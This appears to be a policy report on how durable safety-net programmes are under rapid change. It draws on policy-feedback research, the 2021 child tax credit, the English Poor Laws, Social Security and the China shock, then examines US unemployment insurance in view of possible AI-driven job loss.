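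Legal form matters a lot when the alternative is an executive order, which a later president can simply revoke. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that an agency created by statute faces roughly a third of the yearly risk of termination faced by one created by executive order. The evidence is weaker that protections stronger than an ordinary statute add much. Some states require more than a simple majority to pass a referendum, and Freitas-Groff found that repeal was only slightly less common in those states, though the estimate is noisy. Laws survive mostly because few people try to repeal them, so making repeal harder may add less protection than one would expect.

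Reformers can also weaken the institutions that their opponents would use to reverse a reform. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it set a date for abolishing the board that had protected them from competition, so the industry had no friendly regulator to return to. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but did not change Congress's procedures for granting new ones. Lobbyists soon won new loopholes, some with the support of President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed.

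Feedback researchers acknowledge a weakness in their work: they have mostly studied programmes that succeeded, such as Social Security and Medicare, where anyone would expect to find loyal beneficiaries. Freitas-Groff looked at hundreds of ordinary policies and found no feedback effect. Inattention probably explains why the typical law survives, while organised support matters more for large, expensive programmes that are constantly in the news, as income support during mass unemployment would be.

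Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, think analysts should assess whether a policy will last before it passes. Analysts usually ask whether a proposal is cost-effective and can get enough votes, but rarely whether it will create defenders or enemies once enacted. Patashnik and Weaver offer a checklist of warning signs. A policy that spreads its benefits thinly while imposing large, immediate losses on an organised group is among the most likely to run into trouble.

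### How policies weaken without repeal

Opponents who can't repeal a law can sometimes wait for it to lose its effect. Policy drift occurs when a policy becomes less effective because its rules stay the same while the world changes. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004), which made the idea prominent, describes how American social programmes came to cover fewer of the risks that families faced, even though Congress had repealed very little. The federal minimum wage is a simple example. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 fifteen years later, after inflation had reduced its value by nearly a third.

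Laws that persist can still drift, because the obstacles to repealing them are also obstacles to updating them. A bill to update a benefit has to get through the same committees and Senate as a bill to abolish it, and few voters will ask for the update if they have stopped thinking about the benefit. In its early years, even Social Security was losing popularity to a rival programme until Congress brought forward its payments and made them more generous.

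Underfunding has a similar effect but requires a deliberate decision. A legislature can leave a programme's legal promises in place while cutting the staff who deliver them. Later laws can also weaken earlier ones, as happened to the Affordable Care Act. Republicans opposed it unanimously, then fought it for a decade in Congress, the courts and the states. The law survived, but Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive employer health plans, and a board with powers to limit Medicare spending. Economists had counted on the tax and the board to help control costs. By 2021, twelve states were still refusing to expand Medicaid.

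Predictably, the parts that survived were the ones whose benefits people could see. Millions of people knew that they had gained Medicaid coverage, or that insurers could no longer charge them more for an existing illness. Hardly anyone could see how they benefited from slower growth in health spending, while unions, employers and doctors could see what they would lose from the cost controls. The timing made this worse, because some of the law's costs appeared early but its main benefits didn't begin for three or four years.

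Backlash can also get a policy repealed, even one that began with broad support. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a large majority, adding prescription drug cover and other benefits to Medicare. President Reagan had insisted that older people pay for the new benefits themselves, so the act charged an extra premium that rose with income, up to $800 for the richest. Opponents told older people that all of them would have to pay the $800. Support collapsed, even among those on low incomes, who had the most to gain. Congress repealed the act about a year after passing it.

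Bipartisan support seems to help laws last. Patashnik cites Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to face repeal than one passed with the same number of votes drawn from both parties. This is a problem for anyone planning a new safety net in the 2020s, when major social legislation rarely attracts bipartisan votes.

### The 2021 child tax credit

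Policies are easiest to lose when they have an expiry date, because opponents need only prevent a vote to renew them. The largest recent test was the expansion of the child tax credit in March 2021. Brookings' *The impacts of the 2021 expanded child tax credit* (2022) reports that families could receive up to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older one, and that the government paid half of this in monthly instalments from July to December. Almost all families on low and middle incomes qualified, including those with no earnings. By December the expansion was keeping 3.7 million children out of poverty.

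The expansion had several features that feedback researchers recommend. The payments were large, visible and quick, and they reached the middle class. Democrats made them temporary, partly to limit the cost, and hoped Congress would not dare take them away. But the party had no votes to spare in an evenly divided Senate, and Senator Joe Manchin refused to support the bill that would have extended them. The monthly payments stopped after December.

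One explanation for the expiry of the expanded Child Tax Credit is that too few voters had a stake in it. Washington Monthly's *Nancy Pelosi on the Child Tax Credit* (2021) noted that about 39 million of 121 million households were receiving the payments. Another explanation is that recipients thought the payments were temporary, so they didn't organise to defend them. Natasha Pilkauskas, a poverty researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that some may have mistaken the money for another temporary pandemic payment, since the government had already sent out several.

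In an August 2021 survey of 1,200 people, reported in Good Authority, 57% favoured the expansion and 21% opposed it. Food assistance, a much older programme, had stronger support. The expansion's lead in the polls could not replace an organised group like the one older people have.

Democrats lost support among recipients after the payments ended. The New Republic cites Morning Consult polling in which voters who had received the payments favoured Democrats for Congress by 12 points in late December 2021, but narrowly favoured Republicans by the following April. Inflation and other things were also hurting Democrats in those months, so the lost payments can't explain the whole swing. Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026) provides better evidence, because it relates families' views of the economy to how much money they lost. It estimates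 that each $1,000 of lost benefits lowered consumer sentiment by about 1.7 points, or about five points for a family that lost $3,000 a year, and that the effect lasted through 2024. The payments had mattered a great deal to the people who received them, but their anger didn't bring the payments back.

Child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022 (Shams 2023, *Why This Matters*), partly because other pandemic payments also ended. The ordinary child tax credit, which dates from 1997, continued. In 2025 Congress permanently raised its maximum to $2,200, but again excluded many of the poorest families from the full credit because they earn too little. This is the pattern Freitas-Groff describes for negotiable policies, in which the idea survives in a weaker form.

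Patashnik advises using expiry dates only for programmes whose beneficiaries can defend them politically. He thinks that if Congress gave older people dental cover for three years, it would face heavy pressure to renew it, whichever party was in charge. A programme for people with less political influence should be permanent or run for at least ten years so that it has time to take root. By this reasoning, a new benefit for unemployed people should not have an early expiry date, because they move in and out of the group, have no large organisation of their own, and often hope not to need the benefit for long.

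### How norms spread and collapse

Norms aren't formally enacted or repealed, so there are no survival statistics for them like the ones for programmes. Freitas-Groff's best guess, which is very uncertain, is that culture persists less than policy.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the best-known account of how norms become established. At first a few committed campaigners try to persuade governments one at a time. Once enough states have agreed, often about a third, the rest follow much faster, largely because they want other countries to see them as respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage went through all three stages. It was radical for a government to adopt it in the 1890s, and hardly any country that holds elections debates it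 today.

A norm can be clear and widely accepted and still fail under pressure. Jeffrey Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, compared several rules of war that governments had agreed on before 1939. One forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew to safety. It was precise, and all the major naval powers had accepted it, including Germany. Yet a German submarine sank a passenger liner without warning on the day Britain entered the war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule against poison gas was less widely accepted, since the United States had not ratified the treaty containing it, but the armies fighting in Europe did not use their large stocks of gas against each other in battle.

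Fear of retaliation explains part of the difference, but each side could retaliate against merchant ships too. Legro attributes the difference to the habits of the armed forces. Most armies disliked gas and had made few plans to use it first, whereas the German navy had built its submarine force around attacking merchant shipping. The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before attacking was also impractical, because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning became an easy target. A norm seems to hold better when the organisations that must obey it have built it into their training and plans, and when obeying it doesn't defeat the purpose of a new technology.

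Norms among ordinary people can change faster still, because they depend on what people believe about each other. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered Americans a bonus around the time of the 2016 presidential election if they agreed to a donation to an anti-immigration group. Before the election, people were less willing to agree if others might find out. That reluctance disappeared among participants who learned that Donald Trump was almost certain to win their state, and after his victory it had disappeared generally. Participants' private views had hardly changed, but they had learned that more people shared those views than they had thought, so the social penalty for expressing them seemed smaller.

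The expectation that adults should earn their living might follow the same pattern, though no study has tested this. If AI took many respectable jobs within a year or two, many people would know someone who was out of work through no fault of their own, and the stigma of unemployment could fade quickly. If the losses were slow and fell mostly on young people who never got a first job, older people might keep treating unemployment as a personal failing for a long time.

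### Would the same patterns hold during very rapid change?

All the evidence on policies comes from an economy that changed slowly compared with what some AI forecasters expect. Freitas-Groff's sample covers a century that included the Great Depression and two world wars, but the referendum policies in it usually had decades in which people could forget about them.

If old policies survive because nobody is thinking about them, they may become much less secure once people pay attention. Few voters have a view on how their state finances unemployment benefits, but if unemployment reached 12%, it could be the main issue in an election. Congress might then improve the system or dismantle it, and the system's long history of being ignored would be little help in predicting which. Policies with organised supporters might survive better than forgotten ones in those conditions, which is the reverse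 of the pattern among referendums in ordinary times.

Drift would also speed up. The minimum wage took fifteen years to lose nearly a third of its value, which left plenty of time to notice the loss and correct it. If the economy went through fifteen years' worth of change in three, a benefit with fixed rules could become inadequate within a single term of Congress, while amending it would still take as long as it does now. A policy that adjusts by formula would be less exposed to drift, provided the formula tracks the right measure.

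A programme's age also matters. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, a programme that Congress adopted in 2027 would be three years old, still in the period when programmes are most vulnerable, and would probably have few organised defenders. Unemployment insurance, which dates from the Social Security Act of 1935, would be 95. This favours improving old programmes over creating new ones, but an improvement is itself a new policy and can be just as fragile. For example, the expansion of the child tax credit lapsed even though the credit itself was 24 years old.

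## Which institutions survived earlier periods of rapid technological change?

England's Poor Laws faced the Industrial Revolution, which began when they were already more than 150 years old. American unemployment insurance has come through recessions and a pandemic, but no shock that large. The American Social Security Act, the aid Congress offered to workers displaced by trade, and the labour-market systems of Denmark and Sweden also faced smaller shocks. However, they are closer to present-day conditions, and economists know much more about what happened to the workers.

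### The English Poor Laws

By 1601 Parliament had made every parish in England responsible for supporting people who could not support themselves. Local overseers collected a property tax, the poor rate, and paid it out to the old, the sick, orphans, and people without work. *English Poor Laws* (Boyer 2002) reports that most recipients in the 17th century were elderly people, orphans, and widows with young children. By 1820 nearly two-thirds of recipients in the south and east were male, and many more than before were of working age.

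Poor families there had lost several sources of income at once. Farm labourers' real wages in fifteen southern counties fell by 19% between the late 1760s and 1795, and the wool spinning that women and children did at home was disappearing. Many parishes responded by topping up wages. The best-known scale, which magistrates adopted at Speenhamland in Berkshire in 1795, guaranteed each household a weekly income based on the price of bread and family size. Parishes typically used such scales only while food was expensive. Relief spending rose from 1% of GDP around 1750 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20.

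Beating grain from its husks by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income when horse-powered threshing machines arrived and made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports winter unemployment of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. In 1830 labourers began setting fires and smashing machines, in what became the largest wave of unrest in English history. Riots were about twice as likely in parishes with threshing machines (26%) as in those without (14%). Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with soil better suited to wheat had more riots. Parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, had fewer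 riots.

In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies consider safety nets and alternative employment instead of slowing technology. But England already had a safety net, and it spent more on relief than its continental neighbours. Relief didn't prevent the riots that the machines helped provoke, and the riots helped persuade the government to appoint a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws in 1832. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 kept the right to relief but expected able-bodied applicants to enter a workhouse, where life was deliberately monotonous and confining. The machines had increased the need for relief, but this political reaction cut it, and real spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841.

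Wages rose very slowly during industrialisation. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by 11.6%. Earnings then fell further behind output per worker for two decades before largely catching up by 1850. Some popular accounts describe a much wider gap, such as that of the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in which output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Using newer estimates of output and prices, Crafts finds that the labour share changed little, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits took a growing share of national income, but mostly at the expense of landowners. If Crafts is right, the Poor Laws were never tested by a fall in the labour share anywhere near as large as the one in Anthropic's extreme case.

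### Did poor relief discourage work?

The Royal Commission thought relief made labourers idle and kept them in villages that did not need them, and it had some reason to. Of the 261 rural parishes surveyed in 1832–33, 81 guaranteed a family with three young children an income at least as high as a farm labourer's ordinary wage. A father in those parishes apparently gained nothing by working harder, because the parish would reduce his relief by whatever extra he earned.

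*Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) tested the Commission's claim by comparing parishes that cut relief by different amounts. Parishes that had been spending more than £0.60 a head reduced their spending from £1.07 to £0.68 on average, while the others barely changed. The poor rate reduced what tenants would pay for land, so cutting it should have raised rents. If relief had only transferred money from landowners to the poor, each £1 saved would have added about £1 to rents. If relief had also made labourers less productive, each £1 saved would have added more than £1, because labourers would have worked harder after the cuts and made farms more profitable.

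Rents rose by only about £0.25 for each £1 saved, or by about £1 without controls for differences between parishes. Neither result suggests that relief imposed a cost beyond the money it transferred. The cuts also did not cause labourers to leave the worst-affected parishes, though they should have if relief had been keeping labourers there. This evidence is indirect, because Clark and Page could not observe how hard anyone worked and had to estimate earlier rents from individual plots of land. But a disincentive as large as the Commission described would probably have shown up.

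Clark and Page think that much of the relief had been subsidising farmers, who had to pay higher wages when it was cut. Boyer had similarly argued that large farmers in grain-growing areas dominated parish government, laid off workers in winter and left other taxpayers to help support those workers until the harvest. Clark and Page doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because few farmers ran towns, yet towns in the south-east also paid far more relief per head than towns in the north (£0.78 against £0.25).

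*The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (Green, Mesevage and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the law's welfare cuts raised mortality among children aged one to four by 8–10% and lowered rural life expectancy by 2–4%. *Welfare Cuts and Crime* (Melander and Miotto, 2023) finds that the cuts increased non-violent property crime, such as theft and poaching, by about 17%. The effect was strongest in winter, when farm work was scarce.

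More children died even if farmers were making up for the lost relief with higher wages, probably because relief had risen with family size and wages did not. King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025) identifies the loss of family allowances as a key factor in the deaths. Large families could therefore have lost a lot even where average pay went up.

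### How the Poor Laws ended

The Poor Laws stayed in force for another 114 years after the 1834 reform, but the help they provided kept changing, sometimes without any new law. In the 1870s local officials turned against giving people money in their own homes. Central government encouraged them, as did a charity that thought such payments destroyed self-reliance, and the number of recipients fell by a third in five years. Boyer also describes a change in the norm. Before 1870 much of the working class regarded relief as a right, but by 1900 most workers thought it shameful. In York that year 3,451 people received relief, while an estimated 7,230 were too poor to afford basic necessities.

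Even so, the Poor Law was useful when mass unemployment came. Britain had introduced unemployment insurance in 1911 and extended it to most workers in 1920, but many people didn't qualify or had used up their benefits, so they turned to the Poor Law. The number of people on relief rose from 748,000 in 1914 to 1,449,000 in 1922 and averaged nearly 1.4 million until 1938. Almost all the additional recipients in the early 1920s got help at home, despite the reformers' long campaign for the workhouse. Parliament gradually moved recipients to other programmes and repealed the Poor Laws in 1948, once it had replacements.

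### The Social Security Act of 1935

Some programmes in the Social Security Act had a much longer history than others. Illinois introduced statewide payments for widowed mothers in 1911, and eighteen more states did so by 1913, according to the Social Security Administration. *Gender in Early US Social Policy* reports that six states had pension laws for poor older people before the Depression began in 1929, and 36 had them by August 1935. Most of these pensions were small. Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, which designed the act, found that states usually capped them at $15 to $30 a month and that the earliest laws had left counties to fund them. The act gave states federal grants to expand both kinds of payment. About ten states had already made their old-age laws more generous in 1935 because they expected federal money.

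The contributory pension, now usually called Social Security, had no such predecessor in the states. It required a record of every covered worker's earnings over decades. *Old-Age and Survivors Insurance* (1955) explains that the government began with commerce and industry because employers there could report wages from the books they already kept. The new programme therefore also built on existing administration, in this case that of private firms.

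The Social Security Act of 1935 left out about half of all jobs, including farm work and domestic service. Those two occupations employed 65% of Black workers and 27% of white workers. Many historians believe that Southern Democrats in Congress excluded them to protect the South's supply of cheap Black labour. DeWitt (2010), a historian at the Social Security Administration, disagrees. Roosevelt's committee had recommended covering all employees, but Treasury officials objected because they thought the government could not collect payroll taxes from farm labourers and servants. DeWitt also points out that about three-quarters of the excluded farm and domestic workers were white.

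DeWitt makes a good case that the proposal came from the Treasury. It is less clear why Congress accepted it so readily, and members could have had more than one motive. Whatever their motives, a rule based on administrative convenience excluded Black workers at more than twice the rate of white workers. Congress did not begin to correct it until fifteen years later, when the 1950 amendments extended coverage to about 9.8 million more people, including many regularly employed farm and domestic workers.

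The other programmes Congress created in the same act are a useful comparison for the pension. The pension and unemployment insurance are still in force. Congress replaced the grants for poor older people with a federal programme that began in 1974, and ended the entitlement to aid for poor families with children in 1996. Workers qualified for the surviving programmes through their jobs, while the others required people to prove they were poor. This fits what researchers have found about dedicated funding and organised beneficiaries, although poor older people did get a replacement.

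The pension also lasted because Congress kept changing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2014) records these decisions. By 1950 inflation had badly eroded the original benefits, and Congress raised them by about 77%. In 1972 it passed a law to adjust them for inflation automatically. These changes kept the pension working, but they don't show that it could cope with a collapse in demand for human work, since payroll taxes still pay for most of it.

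### The China shock

From the late 1990s, rapidly growing imports from China put many American factories out of business. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors estimated in 2016 that the United States lost between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs to this competition from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing towns, particularly in the South and Midwest. Imports stopped surging around 2010, but in 2021 Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the worst-affected places was still depressed in 2019.

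Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and extended income support for this kind of job loss. But workers had to petition the Labor Department and show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and few of those affected received anything. Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculated in 2013 that when an area's imports from China rose by $1,000 per worker, annual government payments to its residents rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance provided 23 cents of that. Disability, medical and retirement benefits, which weren't designed for trade shocks, provided far more.

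The programme seems to have helped the workers it did reach, which is more than most older evaluations suggested. Some Labor Department investigators approve more petitions than others, and groups of workers are assigned to them almost at random. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this variation in a 2018 paper to estimate that approval raised workers' total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, although by the end of the decade their annual earnings were no longer higher than they would have been without it. When the programme lapsed in July 2022, the department stopped approving new groups of workers, but people who already qualified could keep their benefits.

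In *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use*, Stout (2025), of the International Center for Law & Economics, blames American institutions for the lasting damage. Stout argues that jobs were available elsewhere, but people had been moving less since the 1980s, retraining was weak and local safety nets were thin. The long recovery does suggest that the adjustment programmes failed. But Stout probably goes too far in treating the size of the shock as secondary, since better retraining would not have reopened the factories. The argument also depends on jobs being available elsewhere, and they might not be if AI reduced demand for workers across the whole country.

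### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden faced competition from the same imports but gave much stronger support to people who lost their jobs. Denmark has subsidised unemployment insurance funds since 1907. Members can receive up to 90% of their previous earnings, subject to a ceiling, and since the 1990s claimants have had to accept training, work placements or help with finding a job. In return, employers can dismiss workers fairly easily. In Sweden, employers and unions have run "job security councils" since 1974. Employers fund the councils, whose advisers can start helping workers as soon as they receive notice.

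Most displaced workers in these countries find another job quickly. OECD research published in 2013 found that more than 80% of displaced Swedish workers were employed again within a year. In 2023 Antoine Bertheau and colleagues used payroll and tax records to compare job loss in seven European countries. Five years after losing their jobs, Danish and Swedish workers were earning roughly a tenth less than similar workers who had kept theirs. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer people there found work again. Countries that spent more on training and job-search help tended to have smaller losses, but seven countries are too few to show that the spending was the reason.

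Strong institutions did not fully protect workers from the China shock either. The economist Hâle Utar found that Danish textile workers lost substantial earnings after the European Union ended its quotas on Chinese textiles.

In the early 1990s, a banking and property crisis raised Sweden's unemployment rate from under 2% to more than 8% in three years, and the government moved large numbers of people into training and subsidised jobs. Lars Calmfors, Anders Forslund and Maria Hemström reviewed the evidence in 2002 and concluded that training in that decade had done little to improve people's chances of finding work, and that subsidised jobs had partly replaced ordinary ones. Programmes that work well when employers are hiring may do much less when they aren't, even with experienced staff.

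### Comparing the cases

| Institution | What existed beforehand | Main pressure | Still in force? | Did it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Poor Laws | Compulsory parish relief since 1601 | Falling farm wages, threshing machines, later mass unemployment | Until 1948 | Helped many people, but much less generously after 1834 |
| Social Security pension | Employers' wage records | Inflation and large gaps in coverage | Yes | Yes, after Congress extended and raised it |
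| Trade Adjustment Assistance | The programme itself, since 1962 | Imports from China | Closed to new groups since 2022 | Only for the few workers it reached |
| Danish and Swedish support | Insurance funds since 1907, job security councils since 1974 | Imports from China, Sweden's 1990s crisis | Yes | Well when jobs were available, less well in the crisis |

The cases mostly support building on existing administrative systems. Social Security could start collecting contributions within two years because employers already kept wage records, and Swedish advisers can act quickly because employers tell them about layoffs in advance. Trade Adjustment Assistance had to investigate the cause of each layoff before it could help anyone. Displaced workers need income whether they lost their jobs to imports, software or poor management, so a programme for people displaced by AI would repeat this mistake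 if it required proof that AI was responsible.

Programs that rely on existing administration also inherit its gaps and vested interests. Employers' records left out servants and farm labourers in 1935, and today they would leave out many gig workers and graduates whom no firm has hired. Parish government gave English farmers a way to make their neighbours pay part of their wage bill. A modern wage subsidy run through employers could have a similar problem.

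### Why this is weak evidence for AI

Four cases can't show how often institutions survive, particularly when they are well known partly because they lasted or failed dramatically. A fuller history would include more institutions that disappeared. England's monasteries and religious guilds, for example, supported many of the poor until the Crown dissolved them in the 1530s and 1540s, which is part of the reason Parliament needed the Poor Laws. The countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effects of their institutions. Denmark and Sweden are small, and a far larger share of their workers belong to unions than in the United States.

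The earlier changes were also slow. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but the great wave of riots came 44 years later. Output per worker in Britain grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. The China shock took about a decade and mainly affected manufacturing. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) argue that AI is different because it affects many sectors at once and develops much faster than the law. They expect AI to magnify existing differences between countries' institutions, as the Black Death did in the 14th century. The plague made workers scarce throughout Europe. This weakened feudalism in the west, but lords in the east held down wages and strengthened serfdom.

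The analogy with the plague is loose, because the plague made workers scarcer and AI could make them less scarce. That would matter a lot for a safety net designed to help people into new jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%.

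## Does unemployment insurance work when unemployment lasts for years?

Workers who lose their jobs when unemployment is high lose more earnings and are more likely to run out of unemployment insurance. Many run out even in a fairly normal labour market. In the year to July 2026, 36% of American claimants used up their regular benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

### Who qualifies and what they get

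Federal law sets the outline of the American system, and 53 state and territorial programmes set the detailed rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), a claimant must usually have earned enough in covered work over a 12-month period, have lost the job through no fault of their own, and be able to work and actively looking. People who quit without good cause generally get nothing.

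Most states set the weekly payment at half of the claimant's previous average wage, up to a maximum that varies widely by state. The maximum is $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state, according to the National Employment Law Project's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*. The average payment in the year to July was $492. Because of the caps, benefits replace less than 40% of wages on average, according to *Unemployment insurance* (Perez, 2025), published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions.

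States usually limit unemployment benefits to 26 weeks, but some set a different limit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) gives a range from 12 weeks under some economic conditions in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina to 30 weeks in Massachusetts. A federal extension can add 13 or 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but no state has qualified since April 2022.

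About 1.87 million people were claiming unemployment benefits in mid-July 2026. The country had roughly 7.2 million unemployed people in October, so probably only about a quarter of them were receiving benefits. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported in May that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits was close to a record low.

Some of the others have used up their benefits, and many never qualified. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* counts 16.5 million self-employed Americans in 2025, most of whom have no coverage. Most new graduates and people returning to work after being ill or caring for a relative also lack coverage, as do many part-time workers. Others could claim but don't. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites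 a 2022 government finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, often because the rules confused them or the application was too complicated.

Congress showed in 2020 that it can widen coverage quickly. It temporarily included gig workers and the self-employed, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%. State rules still made a large difference, with 90% receiving benefits in California and 25% in Florida. Equitable Growth now favours a permanent jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for insurance. Of the changes reformers propose, this one would most help graduates who can't get hired.

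### Who pays for it

Employers finance almost all of the system through payroll taxes. A federal tax of 0.6% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or at most $42, covers administration, loans to states and half of the federal extension. Each state charges a larger tax to pay for regular benefits. Under experience rating, an employer's state tax rate rises as its former staff draw more benefits, up to a maximum.

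To fund unemployment insurance, states have to tax only the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, and the median state taxed the first $14,000 in 2025. Raderman (2026) finds in *Back to the base-ics* that states that raise this amount automatically as wages grow have kept taxing a steady share of total wages. In other states, that share has shrunk considerably over 25 years, and higher tax rates have not made up for it.

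The revenue goes into state trust funds, which should grow in good years and shrink in bad ones. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) judges each fund by comparing its reserves with past costs:

solvency multiple = (reserves ÷ total annual wages) ÷ (average of benefits ÷ wages in the three costliest of the last 20 years)

The recommended minimum is a multiple of 1, which means the fund could pay for about one very bad year without new revenue. At the start of 2026 only 18 states met this minimum, compared with 31 just before the pandemic. California last met it in 1990 and owed the federal government $21.4 billion. States that run out of money can borrow to keep paying claimants, but employers face higher federal taxes if the state is slow to repay.

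If the economy remains stable, the U.S. Department of Labor projects that the funds' combined reserves, net of loans, will roughly double to $132 billion by 2031. But even a fully funded system is prepared only for one bad year followed by a recovery, not for a decade of high unemployment.

Experience rating also works badly when a firm permanently replaces its staff. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that caps on the tax let firms with many layoffs avoid the full cost. Suppose a firm replaces 80 of its 100 workers with software, in a state that taxes only $7,000 of pay and has a top rate of 5.4%, the lowest that federal law allows. If each of the 80 draws $500 a week for 26 weeks, they cost the fund $1.04 million. The firm's tax on its remaining staff is then at most

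20 × $7,000 × 5.4% = $7,560 a year

At that rate, the employer would need more than a century to repay the benefits its former workers received. Other employers make up the difference, and they may be the ones still employing people.

The time limit protects the funds at the claimants' expense. Someone out of work for five years costs the fund no more than someone out for six months.

### What it replaces over two years or ten

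A hypothetical worker who earned $1,000 a week receives half of that in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks. Over two years without work, the worker loses $104,000 in pay and receives $13,000 in benefits, or 12.5% of the lost pay. Doubling the limit to 52 weeks would raise the share to 25%. Many states would pay less. Florida, for example, pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks.

| Benefit | Total paid | Share of pay lost over 2 years | Share of pay lost over 10 years |
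|---|---|---|---|
| $275 for 12 weeks (Florida's maximum) | $3,300 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| $500 for 26 weeks | $13,000 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| $500 for 52 weeks | $26,000 | 25% | 5% |

The case for longer unemployment benefits looks strong when someone is in a second year without work, but by the tenth year it hardly matters whether the benefits lasted 26 weeks or 52.

Many workers who lose their job also lose their health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme, ahead of any problem in the labour market. Workers can usually keep their employer's plan for a while, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF, so half a year of cover would use up the $13,000. Many families would have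 to find a cheaper plan or apply for Medicaid.

### Germany's second tier

Germany pays insurance for longer, and has a second benefit for people who use it up. Unemployed people who have contributed for long enough receive 60% of their previous take-home pay, or 67% if they have children. Most workers under 50 can draw this for up to a year, and those aged 58 or over for up to two. After that they can claim a basic allowance, which in 2025 paid a single adult €563 a month plus reasonable rent and heating. The allowance has no time limit, but it depends on the household's income and savings, and claimants have to cooperate with the job centre. Taxes fund it, so a graduate who has never paid contributions can claim it.

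Suppose a single worker with few savings took home €3,000 a month and now pays €500 in rent and heating. In the first year of unemployment, insurance pays €1,800 a month. In the second, the allowance pays €1,063 a month. Over the two years, the worker receives about 48% of the lost pay. Over ten years, insurance replaces only 6% of the lost pay and the allowance about 32%. The American percentages are shares of pay before tax, so the comparison is rough, but this difference can't explain the whole gap.

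The United States has nothing equivalent for a single adult. Food assistance is the main help available, and most adults without young children can get it for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month.

A second tier can last for decades and still become much less generous, as Germany's did. Until 2005, people who used up their insurance could receive a little over half of their former take-home pay indefinitely, subject to a means test. A reform replaced this with the flat allowance and cut the income of many long-term unemployed people who had earned good wages.

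### What happens when the payments stop

In 2019 the economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used anonymised bank records from JPMorgan Chase to follow families through unemployment. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when the job ended, then by less than 1% a month while benefits continued. When benefits ran out, it fell by about 12% at once.

The families could have known months in advance when their benefits would end, but most had not saved for it. Ganong and Noel therefore estimate that extending benefits does about four times as much to steady families' spending as using the same money to raise weekly payments. Their data come from people with bank accounts, who are probably better off than the average claimant, so spending may fall more among the poorest when benefits end.

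Congress extended benefits after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, but Equitable Growth reports that many recipients still used up their benefits before finding a job. Their income and spending then fell sharply unless they could move to another programme.

### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

During the Great Recession, Congress gradually raised the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to as many as 99. States with high unemployment offered the most weeks, so a simple comparison of states would make long benefits look harmful even if they had no effect. Economists have tried several ways to correct for this.

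Jesse Rothstein used household surveys to follow unemployed people and compare those whose benefits lasted different lengths of time. In 2011 he estimated that the benefit extensions had raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people continuing to look for work when they would otherwise have given up, which raises measured unemployment without reducing employment.

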